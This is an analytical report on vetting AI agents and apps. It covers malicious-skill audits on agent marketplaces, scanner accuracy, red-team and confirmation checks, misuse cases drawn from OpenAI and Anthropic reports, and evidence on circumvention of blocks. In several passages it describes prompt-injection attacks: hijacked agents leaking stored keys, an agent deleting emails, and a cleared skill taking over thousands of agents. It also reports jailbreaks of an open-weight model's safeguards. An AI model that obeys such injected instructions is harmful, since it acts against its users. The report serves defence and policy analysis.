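Marketplaces for agent skills provide the closest evidence of what reviewers can find in software written for agents. Skills are an add-on format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now use it. One marketplace, SkillsMP, lists more than four million skill files.

These marketplaces are riskier than a phone's app store in one respect. When someone approves a skill, the approval usually covers everything the agent can do on that computer, in every later session, and it still applies if the author changes the skill. Li and colleagues call this the "consent gap". In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill that was presented as a GIF maker and also ran ransomware. A phone's sandbox would block much of this, so the rates below don't predict what would happen on phones.

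The best-known audit covered ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to its *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*. One campaign accounted for 335 of them, and without it the rate would have been about 0.2%. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen below 8%, but Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824.

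At about the same time, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, Skills.sh, and confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious. Much of the gap between the two audits is probably because Snyk's team checked cases by hand and didn't have time to look at everything its software had flagged. Both companies sell security tools, so neither has a reason to play down the problem. Eight of the 76 were still available for download when Snyk's report came out.

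### Careless skills and criminal ones

Much higher figures are also in circulation, but they count vulnerable skills rather than malicious ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces that had no mandatory security review and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that somebody could exploit, whereas a malicious skill's author intends harm. For example, a recipe skill that stores a password unprotected is vulnerable, while one that sends the password to a stranger is malicious.

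Liu and colleagues state that their method can't reliably separate malice from carelessness. Their count includes malware, careless programming and risky habits, such as using outside code without fixing its version. They found patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent in 5.2% of the skills, about 1,600. The highest rate, 67.4%, was among skills for security testing. That rate is largely an artefact, because a tool that looks for weaknesses has to do many of the things an attacker does.

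The 26.1% figure could also be too high or too low. When the researchers compared their software with their own manual labels, 86.7% of its flags were correct and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. More than 7,000 skills disappeared before the researchers could analyse them, and malicious ones were probably overrepresented among those.

Snyk's report distinguishes malicious skills from vulnerable ones more clearly. Alongside its 76 confirmed malicious skills, it lists 534 skills, 13.4% of the total, with at least one critical issue. A gatekeeper should warn the developer of a vulnerable skill and allow time to fix it, but should remove a malicious skill at once and close the author's account.

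Even experts disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that earlier researchers had picked out of 98,380 and confirmed as malicious. They asked whether each skill's author meant to harm the user and whether the skill could do damage regardless of intent. They agreed that 95 were malicious but judged 34 harmless. The other 28 were either risky without being hostile or impossible to judge.

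### Five scanners, 33 agreements

Reviewers can't check millions of skills by hand, so some marketplaces scan them automatically and show users the results. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that these scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Many of the skills flagged on ClawHub are probably not malicious. The rates differ partly because of the scanners, since ClawHub's own scanner flagged 42% of the skills it checked there and Cisco's flagged 17%.

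Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, nearly a third. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five.

The researchers then examined the projects containing the flagged skills. A skill that opens network connections may look suspicious alone but ordinary inside a project that makes networking software. From the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own AI-based analysis had rated as high risk, they sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and the GitHub project containing it. They were able to check 2,887 pairs, of which only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

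The 0.52% is the share of flagged cases that remained suspicious, not the share of all skills that are malicious. It also excludes ClawHub, where Koi found the large campaign, because skills there have no GitHub project to compare with. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to 15% of the projects could still be bad. The result is good evidence that most flags on Skills.sh are false alarms, but weak evidence about the few that aren't.

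If Skills.sh barred every project with at least one flagged skill, it would lose 46% of its projects, including 61% of those whose skills had more than 1,000 installs. The share is higher for popular projects because they often contain many skills, any of which could be flagged.

In their November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues measured the errors directly by running six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, some from real marketplaces and others written for testing. The table shows the four scanners that marketplaces use, plus skill-vetter, which no marketplace had adopted. Every scanner used Qwen3.6 as its language model except ClawHub's own, which relies on fixed rules.

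| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub's rules never flagged a harmless skill, but they caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. This is because fixed rules catch only what the people who wrote them anticipated. ClawHub also runs the NVIDIA and Tencent scanners, so its users don't depend on those rules alone.

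In the findings that Yang and colleagues analysed, 36% of the false alarms concerned access to passwords, keys or local data, usually for a legitimate purpose. One skill that makes phone calls to book appointments was blocked for sending its access key back to the service that had issued it. Shopping agents have to handle addresses, logins and payment details, so a scanner that treats such access as a warning sign will flag nearly all of them.

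The scanners with language models also missed malicious skills, and in most of these cases they had found the malicious instruction but then rated it too minor to block or dismissed it on a second look.

### Forty-two false alarms for each catch

A scanner's usefulness also depends on how rare malicious skills are. If the 157 found among 98,380 are typical, about 160 of every 100,000 skills are malicious. At the error rates in the table, skill-vetter would catch about 149 of them, miss 11, and flag about 6,290 harmless skills, or 42 for each malicious one it caught. The real ratio might be lower, because some of the harmless skills in the test resembled malicious ones. Even so, staff would have to review thousands of flagged skills to find the few malicious ones, or reject thousands of honest developers' skills.

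Combining vetting methods can reduce false alarms. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a system that uses cheap rules to pass obviously harmless skills and a language model to examine the rest. Three more models vote on the worst cases, and a human reviews those on which they disagree. On 390 labelled skills, two existing scanners wrongly flagged 44.8% and 91.6% of the harmless ones. The layered system wrongly flagged 1.5% and still caught 52 of the 55 malicious skills, at an average cost of less than a cent per skill. However, Hou and Yang also assembled the test, and many of the skills in it shared authors, so a new attacker might evade the system more often. If the result held in a real marketplace, false alarms per 100,000 skills would fall to about 1,500.

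Users can't rely on download numbers either. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills, and more than 90% of the popular ones failed. Other scanners often raise false alarms, so the strictness of the audit probably explains much of that failure rate. The paper's more convincing finding is that two skills that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when one reads private messages and the other posts to public websites. A store with 1,000 skills would have 499,500 pairs to check, as well as larger combinations, since some users will install ten skills at once.

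A scan also checks a skill only as it exists that day. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill that a community project had reviewed and every scanner had cleared, because nobody had checked the harmful instructions. Li and colleagues cite a survey by the same group in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on instructions from outside sources, most of them presumably for innocent reasons such as keeping documentation current.

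### Checks that suit an agent

A gatekeeper can check who is responsible for an agent, how much damage it could cause, how often it fails under test and what happens after a failure, but it can't certify everything the agent will do. The independent certifiers in the EU's Android plan will have to choose among the same checks. The table rates six of these checks against the harms an agent can do to its own user.

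| Check | Malicious developer | Prompt injection | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Good at stopping repeat offenders | None | None |
| Requested permissions | Good when the agent has a narrow purpose | Limits the damage but detects nothing | Limits the damage but detects nothing |
| Red-team tests | Weak, because the developer can behave well during the test | Good, but gives a failure rate instead of a guarantee | Good for common mistakes |
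| Confirmation before payments | Partial, if the phone or bank asks | Good, if the user reads the request | Good |
| Incident reporting | Good, but only after someone has lost out | Partial, because victims may not notice | Good |
| Re-testing after model changes | Weak | Good | Good |

Verifying developers' identities would have hindered the repeat offenders on ClawHub, as Google expects it to on Android. Li and colleagues report that security researchers traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to only twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account needed only to be a week old to publish. Verification does not stop an honest developer's agent from obeying a malicious email. It also works only if the verified developer still controls the software. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub projects, which an outsider could have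 taken over.

**Requested permissions** are easy to compare with an agent's stated purpose. A recipe agent that requests access to text messages is suspicious, but a general assistant has a plausible reason to request almost anything. The comparison also helps only if the device holds the agent to the permissions that were approved. The skill format lets an author list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require agent software to enforce the list. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, enforces it, while the company's toolkit for building other agents does not. Phones have an advantage because Android and iOS already enforce permissions.

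Strict limits can make a product easier to vet but less useful. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, offered from 2023 to 2024, could perform only the operations their developers had declared, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publishing it. They were much easier to vet than skills, but they couldn't handle complicated tasks with many steps. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

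Red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack the agent, are the most direct way to measure its vulnerability to prompt injection. Testers should report how often attacks succeed, because an agent that resists an attack once may not resist it the next time. If an agent encounters one malicious page a week and obeys 1% of them, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

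Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many tests. If it withstands 300 attacks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Reviewers can automate the tests, so the number isn't a serious obstacle, but they have to change the attacks regularly. Otherwise developers will train their agents to pass the test, and the measured failure rate won't reliably predict how the agents handle attacks that criminals invent later.

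Confirmation before payments doesn't depend on anyone predicting the attack, and it greatly reduced the risk of mistakes in OpenAI's test of Operator. It works less well if the agent writes the request, because a hijacked agent could misdescribe the purchase. The phone, the shop or the bank should therefore display the amount and the recipient. People also stop reading requests when they see too many, so a gatekeeper would do better to require confirmation only for a few serious actions, such as paying, deleting files or writing to a stranger.

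**Incident reporting** finds faults too rare for tests to reveal. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but a million orders would produce about 100 cases. A server-side agent's records are on the provider's computers, so the gatekeeper would learn about these cases only if providers had to report them.

Reports also have to come early, and platforms have to be able to recall copies already distributed. Throughout July 2026, a malicious skill on Skills.sh collected passwords and access keys, and it was installed more than 1.7 million times. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of learning of it, but copies remained on other sites and on users' computers because the skill format has no way to withdraw them. Apple and Google have an advantage over the skill marketplaces because they can disable apps that people have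 already installed.

**Re-testing after model changes** is the only one of the six that addresses how providers update agents. Li and colleagues suggest tying a user's approval to an exact version of a skill, so any change would require fresh approval. They concede that this would interrupt people with every small update, and propose asking again only when a change is large enough to matter. A store could handle its own approval of agents the same way, running a full set of tests for a new model and a short one for minor revisions.

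An app store can't see which model is running on a provider's servers, so it would have to rely on the provider to announce changes. It could also use an ordinary customer account now and then to have the agent buy groceries, put a few test attacks in the pages the agent reads, and compare the failure rate with the one it recorded at approval.

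## Which kinds of misuse would a vetted-only device stop?

Suppose a gatekeeper ran all of these checks well, and phones accepted only the AI apps that passed. The browser would still open any website, as it does on an iPhone now. Such a phone would help most against the few harms where the offender or the victim can't do without the phone, the harmful service would have failed the checks, and there is no easy substitute.

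Much of the evidence comes from reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe customers they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Neither company can see misuse of other companies' services, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. The reports therefore show that offenders use AI services that any approved list would include, but not how much misuse happens elsewhere.

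### Fake apps that steal logins

Anthropic describes criminals who set up websites offering cheap access to several leading AI models. Visitors downloaded programs that often imitated tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The programs collected every password and login on the computer, including new logins when victims reset their stolen accounts. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and resold the customers' Anthropic accounts.

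A vetted-only device would probably work best against theft through fake apps. The victims want the real product, so they have no reason to get around the check. A criminal would also have trouble convincing a gatekeeper that a fake app came from Anthropic. If the device blocks the fake, the obvious substitute is the genuine app, which leaves the victim better off.

Some people would still seek out the discount, as people do with modified apps. Claude Code is also a programming tool that people mostly run on computers, where the platform's checks are on by default but the owner can turn them off, so the gain would be largest on phones.

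### Hijacked agents and costly mistakes

One criminal in Anthropic's report fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system revealed its stored credentials, including the vendor's access keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques. The attacks happened on companies' servers, so restrictions on phones would not have stopped them.

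Prompt injection also threatens consumer agents, including the most widely used ones, which would pass vetting. Claude for Chrome is in Google's official store, although an early version deleted a user's emails when Anthropic's own testers attacked it. A certifier could still require better defences, such as the safeguards Anthropic added, which roughly halved the success rate of attacks in those tests. Holding every agent to that standard would mostly help people who now use agents with weaker defences.

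Refusing to admit dishonest developers would not have prevented any of the mistakes in OpenAI's early-2025 test of Operator, because a large, identified company had built the model in good faith. A gatekeeper could require every agent to ask for confirmation before consequential steps, a safeguard that prevented most of the harm in that test. But OpenAI and Google already ask for confirmation before many purchases, so the requirement would mainly affect smaller developers that don't.

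### The demand to remove Grok

People who make sexual deepfakes want the harmful result. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real people into sexual images. According to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the images included sexualized depictions of children and altered pictures of women being abused.

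On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked the chief executives of Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X dealt with the problem. PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X* quotes their fallback request, a temporary removal during a full investigation. The senators wanted a written answer by 23 January. They pointed out that Apple's rules ban overtly sexual material. Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk’s X, Grok Apps* reports a second argument, that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, some made in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

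Neither Apple nor Google immediately replied to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026). By then, X had restricted image generation for non-paying users but not for subscribers, according to *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove the Grok app unless the deepfakes stopped. It is less clear what Google did. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its 2026 investigations, the app refused to undress women.

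If Apple and Google had removed the X and Grok apps, anyone could still have opened the X and Grok websites in a phone's browser. Copies already on people's phones would probably have kept working too, as copies of the nudification apps did after the stores removed them.

Apple's warning may well have achieved more than removal would have. Removal changes how people reach a service, but xAI could change the service itself, including for web users. Apple doesn't deserve all the credit, because X was also under pressure from officials around the world.

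Grok would have passed most vetting because its developer was well known and an image generator needs no unusual permissions. A tester would have found that it produced sexual images of real people only by asking it for them.

### Scammers on approved services

Scammers use AI mainly to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that found its victims through social media adverts, and earlier schemes that used text messages and fake job offers. In each case the scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. They didn't need an unvetted app, or even a phone. Their victims received ordinary messages, which a gatekeeper for AI services wouldn't examine.

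Some scams do depend on an app on the victim's phone. Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters that ran on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who used in-app coins to pay for extra messages. The studio told its customers that everyone on the apps was human. It did hire real people to make video calls and follow customers on social media, but the AI characters outnumbered them about three to one.

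The studio designed the apps to deceive Apple's and Google's reviewers. One component became active only during store review. Another let the studio hide its outside payment system from reviewers. The studio also changed the names in the code between apps so that the stores would not connect the apps to each other.

A rule that admitted only vetted AI services would probably have missed these apps. They claimed not to use AI, so the studio would have had no reason to submit them as AI services. They ran on Claude, which would be on the approved list. Even Anthropic had trouble recognising the fraud from individual conversations, because the instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

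### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and who produced much of the centre's published research. The Russians used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they also used it to write updates for their bosses.

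The Iranians invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The Iranians also generated social media comments, which drew little attention.

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russians used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. The Iranians used VPNs too. A rule about which apps a phone may install would have been easier to avoid than OpenAI's location check, because both groups could have used a computer instead.

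Anthropic reports similar work by private companies. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 fake news sites. Few real readers seem to have responded, and most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases had little effect. State media, which already had an audience, had the widest reach.

Some of the barriers that worked were the providers' own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But offenders can often turn to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models for different parts of one operation. OpenAI also says the two October campaigns closely resembled campaigns from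 before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Taking ChatGPT away would have slowed these campaigns, but probably not ended them.

### Cyberattacks and stolen keys

The attackers in Anthropic's report ranged from a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations to a French-speaking activist working alone. The activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 organisations. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

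These attackers worked at computers and used Claude, which any gatekeeper would probably approve. The activist ran the campaign for a month with access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the attacks looked like those customers' own activity. Checking the attacker's device can't do much to prevent the use of stolen keys.

Gatekeepers could also catch passwords and keys that developers leave in their apps' code. A member of the criminal group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps from several stores and searched them for these secrets. A store could run the same search before publishing an app and tell the developer to remove any it found.

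Device restrictions wouldn't protect many of the victims either, because attackers can exploit software that every gatekeeper approves, such as the Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers gave the model security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read any file on the computer.

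### Models that nobody can withdraw

GLM-5.3 also matters because it is an open-weight model, so its maker can't control who uses it. The provider of a closed model such as Claude can refuse a request or ban a customer, but nobody can do that to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The user can also alter the model to remove its refusals.

The refusals may be weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found something similar when it tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On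 safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses.

Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, which limits how well restrictions on closed models can keep the most dangerous abilities away from offenders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the benchmark score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out in November. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

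Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Open models may have seen some of the public questions in training, so the longer estimate could be more accurate.

In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found in July that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. That lag isn't much protection, because the attackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models instead of its strongest ones.

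A home computer can't run the leading open models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes. Holding them would take more than 40 such cards, so most people who want a model of this size rent a server.

Smaller models can run on home computers, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. If that still holds, a well-equipped home computer can now run something about as capable as the best models of late 2025, at least on benchmarks. That is enough to write scam messages or create fake journalists. Some models even fit on a phone. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers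 in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants by pointing a phone at a leaf, with no signal. A vetted-only phone could block an app containing an unapproved model, but it could not stop someone from running that model on a laptop.

### Children

Children depend on their phones more than most offenders do, because they usually can't buy another and a parent chooses the phone and can set its restrictions. A young child would therefore find it hard to get around a short list of approved AI services, especially if the parent also restricted the browser. A teenager could get around it more easily by using a website, a school laptop or a friend's phone.

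Deciding what goes on the approved list is the harder problem. The Tech Transparency Project used test accounts for a 13-year-old and found sexualized-image apps in stores that already review every app. Vetting would help only if it were stricter than those reviews and covered whether a service suits a child as well as whether it is malware.

### People who wouldn't take the trouble

Most of this evidence concerns determined offenders, such as a Russian intelligence officer, so it makes gatekeeping look weaker than it is. Many people who misuse AI drop an idea if carrying it out takes more than a few minutes.

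The Grok episode suggests that convenience matters a great deal. Nudification apps and websites existed long before January 2026, but when X users could make a sexual image by replying to a post, they made so many that governments intervened within days. Some of these users had probably tried other tools before, but the sudden increase is hard to explain unless many were doing it for the first time.

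A hypothetical example shows why the same barrier can work against one harm and fail against another. Suppose 1,000 people would make a sexual deepfake if an approved app offered it, 900 of them only on impulse. If removing the app makes 60% of the impulsive group give up, 540 fewer people make one. If each person would do about the same amount of harm, total harm falls by 54%.

Suppose 1,000 people would use AI to attack computer systems, and the 900 casual ones cause 5% of the damage. If 60% of the casual attackers give up, the damage falls by only 3%, because the other 100 people cause 95% of it and carry on. The lone activist Anthropic described, who made 14 break-ins, would be among those 100.

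Deterring casual offenders has a drawback if the others move to open-weight models. Anthropic points out that it can sometimes detect an influence campaign while its operators are still planning it, before anything appears on social media. Nobody can monitor a model running on an offender's own computer in this way.

The table rates how much a vetted-only phone would probably reduce each harm. The ratings are judgements based on the cases, because none of them involved a phone with this restriction.

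| Harm | Recent case | Substitute | Likely effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake AI apps that steal data | Programs posing as Claude Code, 2026 | The genuine app | Large | Victims don't want the fake, and identity checks would expose it |
| Use by children | 135 image apps open to a 13-year-old's account, 2026 | The browser or another device | Partial | Children have few devices, but stores had approved all these apps |
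| Hijacked agents | Claude for Chrome deleting emails in a test, 2025 | Not needed, because the approved agent is at risk | Partial | A certifier can require better defences, but some attacks will succeed |
| Costly mistakes | Errors in OpenAI's Operator test, 2025 | Not needed, because approved agents make mistakes too | Partial | A certifier can require confirmation, which leading services already use |
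| Sexual deepfakes | Grok, 2026 | Websites and downloadable image models | Partial | Impulsive users may give up, but others can open a browser |
| Scams | Dating apps with AI characters, 2026 | Another AI service, or human writers | Small | Scammers use approved services, and most victims need only receive a message |
| Influence campaigns | Russian and Iranian use of ChatGPT, 2026 | VPNs, other models and hired staff | Small | Operators work on computers and could continue without AI |
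| Cyberattacks | A lone activist's break-ins with Claude, 2026 | Stolen keys and open-weight models | Small | A few determined people do most of the damage and don't need a phone |

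## Where do people go when access is blocked?

The deepfake example assumed that 540 people would give up. Nobody has measured how many people would actually give up if their phones accepted only vetted AI services, or how many would settle for an approved service. The rest would move to another channel, which is called displacement. The nearest evidence comes from popular services that became unavailable: ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023, Western AI models in China, and Pornhub in nearly half of the US states.

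### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its objections.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new release of their software. By the third day they were back to normal. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost two days finding a way round the ban.

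There is also some evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, rose 52 points above the level estimated from other EU countries. The rise faded over the next three days. Italians' use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where a user is, went up by about 9% over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

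The next version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), did not support the claim about output. It studied over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, used broader measures of output and found no overall effect. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, possibly because the ChatGPT of 2023 gave them wrong answers they couldn't recognise. The original 50% drop was in releases, which only about 2.4% of the programmers made on a normal day, so the estimate was fragile.

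The revision also weakens the case that programmers got around the ban. If they lost little by going without ChatGPT, their steady output doesn't show that they regained access. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked throughout, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. The searches could equally have faded because people had a working VPN by Thursday or because they had lost interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky now call this part of their evidence tentative, because they had no daily data on VPN use. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study that used the ban, found that VPN searches rose during the ban and fell back afterwards, but it also lacked data on who had used one.

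### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, usually with an identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) measured the response in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* using Google Trends, which reports how often people search for something relative to all searches in the same place. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the law. They registered their method in advance, which limits the scope for picking the analysis with the most striking result. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the leading site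 that ignored them were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports that searches for the main complying site fell 51%.

These percentages can't be added or subtracted, because each has a different starting point. A 24% rise in VPN searches could represent more people than a 51% fall in searches for Pornhub, or far fewer. Searches are also only a loose guide to what people do. Someone may look up VPNs after reading a news story and never install one, and longtime users have no need to search. Google assigns searches to a state by the user's internet address, so a Texan who connects through a server in another state disappears from the Texas figures and appears to have stopped searching.

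Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided most of these problems by observing browsing directly. They used 2022–2024 data from about 555,000 American computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let the research company Comscore record the sites they visited. Comscore assigns each device a fixed location, so a visit through a VPN still counts in the right state. Brown and colleagues compared browsing before and after each Pornhub closure, on devices in states where the site had closed and in states where it was still open.

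Before the restrictions, about half of the time people spent on the 25 largest sites went to ones that never complied. The laws had no direct effect on that half. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the sites that did restrict access, this is what happened in the second month:

| Response | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 59 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 21 |
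| No longer spent on pornography sites | 21 |

The hours add up to 101 because of rounding. Brown and colleagues couldn't observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on sites that should have been blocked for them. People may have spent a little of that time reading the block notice.

In the device data, time on Pornhub fell 54%, close to the 51% fall in searches for the main complying site, so searches were a decent guide to how much use a blocked service lost. They were a poor guide to circumvention, because VPN searches rose by only about a quarter while almost half of Pornhub's former use apparently continued through VPNs. A person may search for a VPN once and then use it every week, so the spike in Italian VPN searches could have led to a lot of use or almost none.

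The figures describe adults who agreed to let Comscore monitor them, and Comscore doesn't see private browsing. Computers made up 87% of the devices, although most visits to pornography sites come from phones. The study has no data on minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and its indirect evidence about them is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but use fell further on computers in homes with children than on those in homes without.

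Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to sites outside the 25 largest, which is encouraging for gatekeepers. Almost everyone who switched went to XVideos or XNXX, which were already popular.

### The British version

Britain's age checks began in July 2025. Unlike in the American case, most large sites stayed open to adults who proved their age with an approved method. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, users completed over 69 million checks across 32 pornography, social media and dating services between July and December 2025.

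Many people also looked for a way around the restrictions. The UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* reports, citing the communications regulator Ofcom, that the number of people using VPN apps each day temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* attributes the figure to the data company Apptopia, and an Ofcom spokesperson told ISPreview that Apptopia produces its estimates with models trained on several kinds of data. Although the figure is an estimate, a doubling is too large to dismiss.

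The 69 million and 750,000 figures suggest that when a block includes an approved way through, large numbers of people use it, and the rush to VPNs partly subsides. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a displacement rate, because one person may pass checks on several services and another may use a VPN every day for work.

### Using ChatGPT where it isn't offered

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China has restrictions of its own. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

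By August 2023, the software detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. It wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, at similar rates in both groups, so false alarms don't explain the gap. Chinese chatbots don't explain it either, because the gap appeared before the first major one opened to the public at the end of August.

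The study can't show that the restrictions had no effect. Chinese scientists have an unusually strong reason to use ChatGPT because they have to publish in a foreign language, and their use might have been even higher with legal access. When Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, use was still about two percentage points higher in the restricted ones. Scientists are also more resourceful than the average phone owner. Even so, more than one in five is a high rate for a product that OpenAI refuses to supply.

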